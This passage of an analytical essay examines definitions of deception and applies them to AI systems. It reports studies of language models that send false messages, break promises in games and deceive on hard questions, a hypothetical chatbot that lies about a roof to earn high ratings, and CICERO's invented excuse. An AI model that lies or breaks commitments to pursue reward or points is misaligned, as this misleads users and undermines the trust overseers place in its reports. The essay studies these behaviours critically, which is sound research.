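The first clause of the definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, as Sahbane and colleagues restate it, is about the victim's decision, not his belief. The distinction makes no difference in the war game, where the opponent decides to hold off, as the signaller wants. But Tom decided to cut his offer, which Mara didn't intend. She satisfies the other two clauses, since Tom has a false belief about the roof and she doesn't share it. If the first clause refers to the decision he actually made, she didn't deceive him under this definition.

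It is surprising that a definition based on intention excludes Mara because her victim didn't do what she hoped he would. This comes very close to requiring that the lie achieve its purpose.

The obvious fix is to require instead that the deceiver intentionally cause the false belief. Mara passes this test on the calculation above, but that calculation replaced her uncertain price with an average. Ward and colleagues' full definition divides an uncertain situation into "settings", each specifying how every chance event turns out. Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome in some settings and not in others.

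They have good reason to count only the smallest set of settings that makes the inequality true. In their example, a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a submarine misses the signal and picks the same direction at random, the spy hasn't intentionally sent it there. Counting only the smallest set excludes such cases.

In Mara's model, nine buyers in ten would pay more for a new roof and the tenth would pay less. If we hold the false belief in place only for buyers who would pay more, silence is worth 0.9 × 310,000 + 0.1 × 300,000 = 309,000. This is more than the 307,500 she expects from lying, so the smallest set leaves out the buyers who would pay less, including Tom. On the full definition, then, Mara would have intentionally deceived most buyers, but she didn't intentionally give Tom his false belief.

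If she had been certain that every buyer would pay more, her model would contain no buyers like Tom, and she would have intended him to believe her. It is very odd that a 10% doubt about his reaction changes this. When she lied, she didn't know which kind of buyer he was, and she wanted him to believe her either way.

We could merge the two kinds of buyers into one setting, because Mara can't tell them apart. Then she did intend Tom's false belief, but the same calculation implies that she also intended his lower offer. If we fix every buyer's offer, including Tom's 285,000, at what it would be after the lie, silence is worth 307,500, the same as the lie. So merging the settings implies that she intended both the belief and the lower offer, whereas keeping them separate implies that she intended neither. The ordinary view is that she intended only the belief.

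A better repair might treat means and ends differently. Mara chose to make whichever buyer came believe something false, so the false belief was her means in every setting she thought possible. The higher price was her end, and she could hope for it only in the settings where the lie would work.

Defining belief by behaviour also causes problems with honest mistakes. On Sahbane and colleagues' definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. Suppose Mara honestly repeats to Tom her letting agent's mistaken claim that the roof is new. If she would have told him the same thing had she known that the roof was old, then on this definition she doesn't believe that it is new. She could therefore satisfy the third clause while saying what she sincerely thinks is true.

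### Which goal is the system's own?

The example stipulates that Mara wanted a high price, but an AI system's goal is much less clear. It might be whatever its developers rewarded in training, the goal it states, the goal someone gave it in a prompt, or the goal that best predicts what it does.

A false answer can serve the goal a system was trained for without serving the goal it was given. Suppose an estate agency tells its chatbot to get the highest price for Mara's house. The chatbot's developers trained it to give answers that users rate highly. Tom asks about the roof, and the chatbot tells him that it is new, although its file gives the roof's real age. Tom enjoys the conversation and gives it five stars, but he cuts his offer by 15,000.

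The chatbot has made Mara's mistake if its goal is a high price, but if its goal is a high rating, it has made no mistake and has achieved that goal. A definition that requires an actual gain would count the lie as deception only if the goal is a high rating. Treating the training reward as a gain is also a problem, because developers usually stop giving rewards when training ends, so a system in use may have no reward left to gain.

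Whether the chatbot intends Tom's false belief also depends on its goal. If Tom gives high ratings because he is pleased to think the roof is new, the false belief is a means to the rating. If he gives high ratings to any answer that sounds confident, the false belief is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car, and the chatbot doesn't intend it under Ward and colleagues' definition.

A system does not always pursue what it was rewarded for. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end because during training that always led to the coin. An observer who assumed that the agent wanted coins would think it was playing badly, even though it was good at reaching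 the end. When researchers trained an agent on levels with coins in many places, it learned to pursue them.

Choosing the goal that best predicts behaviour can allow for mistaken beliefs. Park and colleagues describe a popular view in philosophy that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, Mara can want a higher price because her lie would tend to raise it if she were right about buyers. However, the same behaviour can fit different combinations of goals and beliefs. Mara and Ines told the same lie, although they wanted opposite prices and only Ines knew about the grant.

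One of CICERO's lies is a real example of this difficulty. After a technical fault stopped it from playing for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues say that its goal was to win the game by building trust, but only that the lie "may have helped". CICERO may just have produced the sort of excuse that human players give when they have been away. If so, the lie was unrelated to winning, and CICERO gained nothing from it that we know of.

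Researchers can try to separate such explanations by changing what the system knows. Telling Mara about the grant would stop her from lying, but it wouldn't stop Ines. With an AI system, though, new information may also change which goal it pursues. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. It did so, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Read naively, their test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user how to make it. They suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the new sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

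### False messages that could not pay

Several recent experiments have tested whether language models deceive without being told to. In some of them, the model could not have gained anything by sending a false message.

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple games for points. In the main version, a model chose one of two options and sent the other player a message about its choice before that player chose. They ran each version 144 times with each model and counted how often the message named the option the model had not chosen.

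Taylor and Bergen compared a game in which the players' interests were opposed, so a false message could benefit the sender, with several others. In one, every outcome was worth zero points to both players. In another, the other player had already chosen, so the message could not influence anything. All 18 models sent false messages in at least some conditions. Eleven sent significantly more when a false message could benefit the sender than when every outcome was worth zero, and 11 sent significantly more when the message could still influence the other player. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in only four models.

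A third comparison is closer to Mara's case. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if they both choose A, but B is safe because it earns the same points whatever the other player does. In 244 of the 2,592 trials of this game (about 9%), a model had chosen B but told the other player that it was choosing A. The lie could not earn the model any more points, but another player who believed it and chose A would get nothing.

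Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models may have been protecting themselves by naming the option that was best for both players while secretly taking the safe one. This explains why a model would choose B, but not what it would gain by lying. A model might have wrongly expected to earn more if the other player chose A, a mistake like Mara's. Or it might have sent the kind of friendly message people often send in this game, without connecting it to its own choice.

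Taylor and Bergen discuss several other explanations for their results. Language models are sometimes bad with numbers, so they may have confused the Stag Hunt with the competitive game, whose payoffs look similar. Games like these also appear in the text that models learn from, so a model may be copying a familiar pattern or playing the part of a deceptive character. The instructions also didn't specify what the other player knew. When Taylor and Bergen made this clearer for one model, Llama 3 70B, it sent significantly fewer false messages in the competitive game.

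The Stag Hunt study uses a biological definition of deception, chosen because it doesn't require deciding whether language models have intentions. Under this definition, a lie in the game is deception only if the model had something to gain. The borrowed wording covers a sender that benefits from the receiver's response or *desires* it, and the second alternative might include a sender who is wrong about the benefit. But in practice the study counts a false message as deceptive only if it would help the model follow its instructions when a trusting, rational receiver acted on it. The experiment also had no human receivers, so it measures how often models misreport their choices, not how often they mislead anyone.

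### Broken promises and failed gambles

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, classify broken promises by who gains from them. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rules of six games for three to five players. They told each model what every player, including itself, had publicly promised to do, and the model then privately chose its action. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of the scenarios.

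A player who breaks a promise can gain, with or without harming the group, or lose while helping it. Shi and colleagues call a broken promise "sabotaging" if it helps neither the player nor the group. They judge this by assuming that the other players keep their promises, and they point out that a player who does this may have been betting that someone else would break theirs too.

Their example is the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone suffers badly unless at least one player volunteers, but volunteers do worse than those who benefit without volunteering. Suppose each of three players gets 10 points if anyone volunteers and nothing if no one does, and each volunteer loses 2 points. A model has promised to volunteer, and the other two players have promised not to. If the model keeps its promise, it gets 8 points. If it breaks its promise and each of the others volunteers with probability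 *q*, it gets 10(1 − (1 − *q*)²) points on average. Breaking the promise is better only if *q* is above about 55%.

A model that overestimates *q* can therefore break its promise in the hope of a gain and end up with nothing. The others have good reason not to volunteer if they believe the model will. The more they trust its promise, the worse its gamble becomes, so, like Mara, it can lose because people believed it.

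However, these models were probably not trying to deceive anyone. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises so that every model would face the same situations. No model chose to make a promise it meant to break. At most, a model acted against an expectation that the experimenters had created, and it may not have treated the promise as its own.

The models' written reasoning also shows little sign of a plan to deceive. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking on a scale from never mentioning the promise to discussing whether the others could see what the player did. Most models usually broke their promises without acknowledging it. Shi and colleagues think this looks more like chasing points without reflection than like deliberate deception. But a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its choice, so this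 is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trying to mislead.

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models ordinary questions rather than games and set them no hidden goal. They used two statistical measures of deception, one of which looks for a consistent bias in a model's answers, as if the model were pursuing an objective of its own. For most models, both measures rose as the questions became harder. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models deceive on their own initiative. But models also make more mistakes on harder questions, and a model that is unsure may fall back on a habit that favours one kind of reply. A consistent bias is less likely to be random error, but it doesn't show what the model stood to gain, or whether it expected to gain anything.
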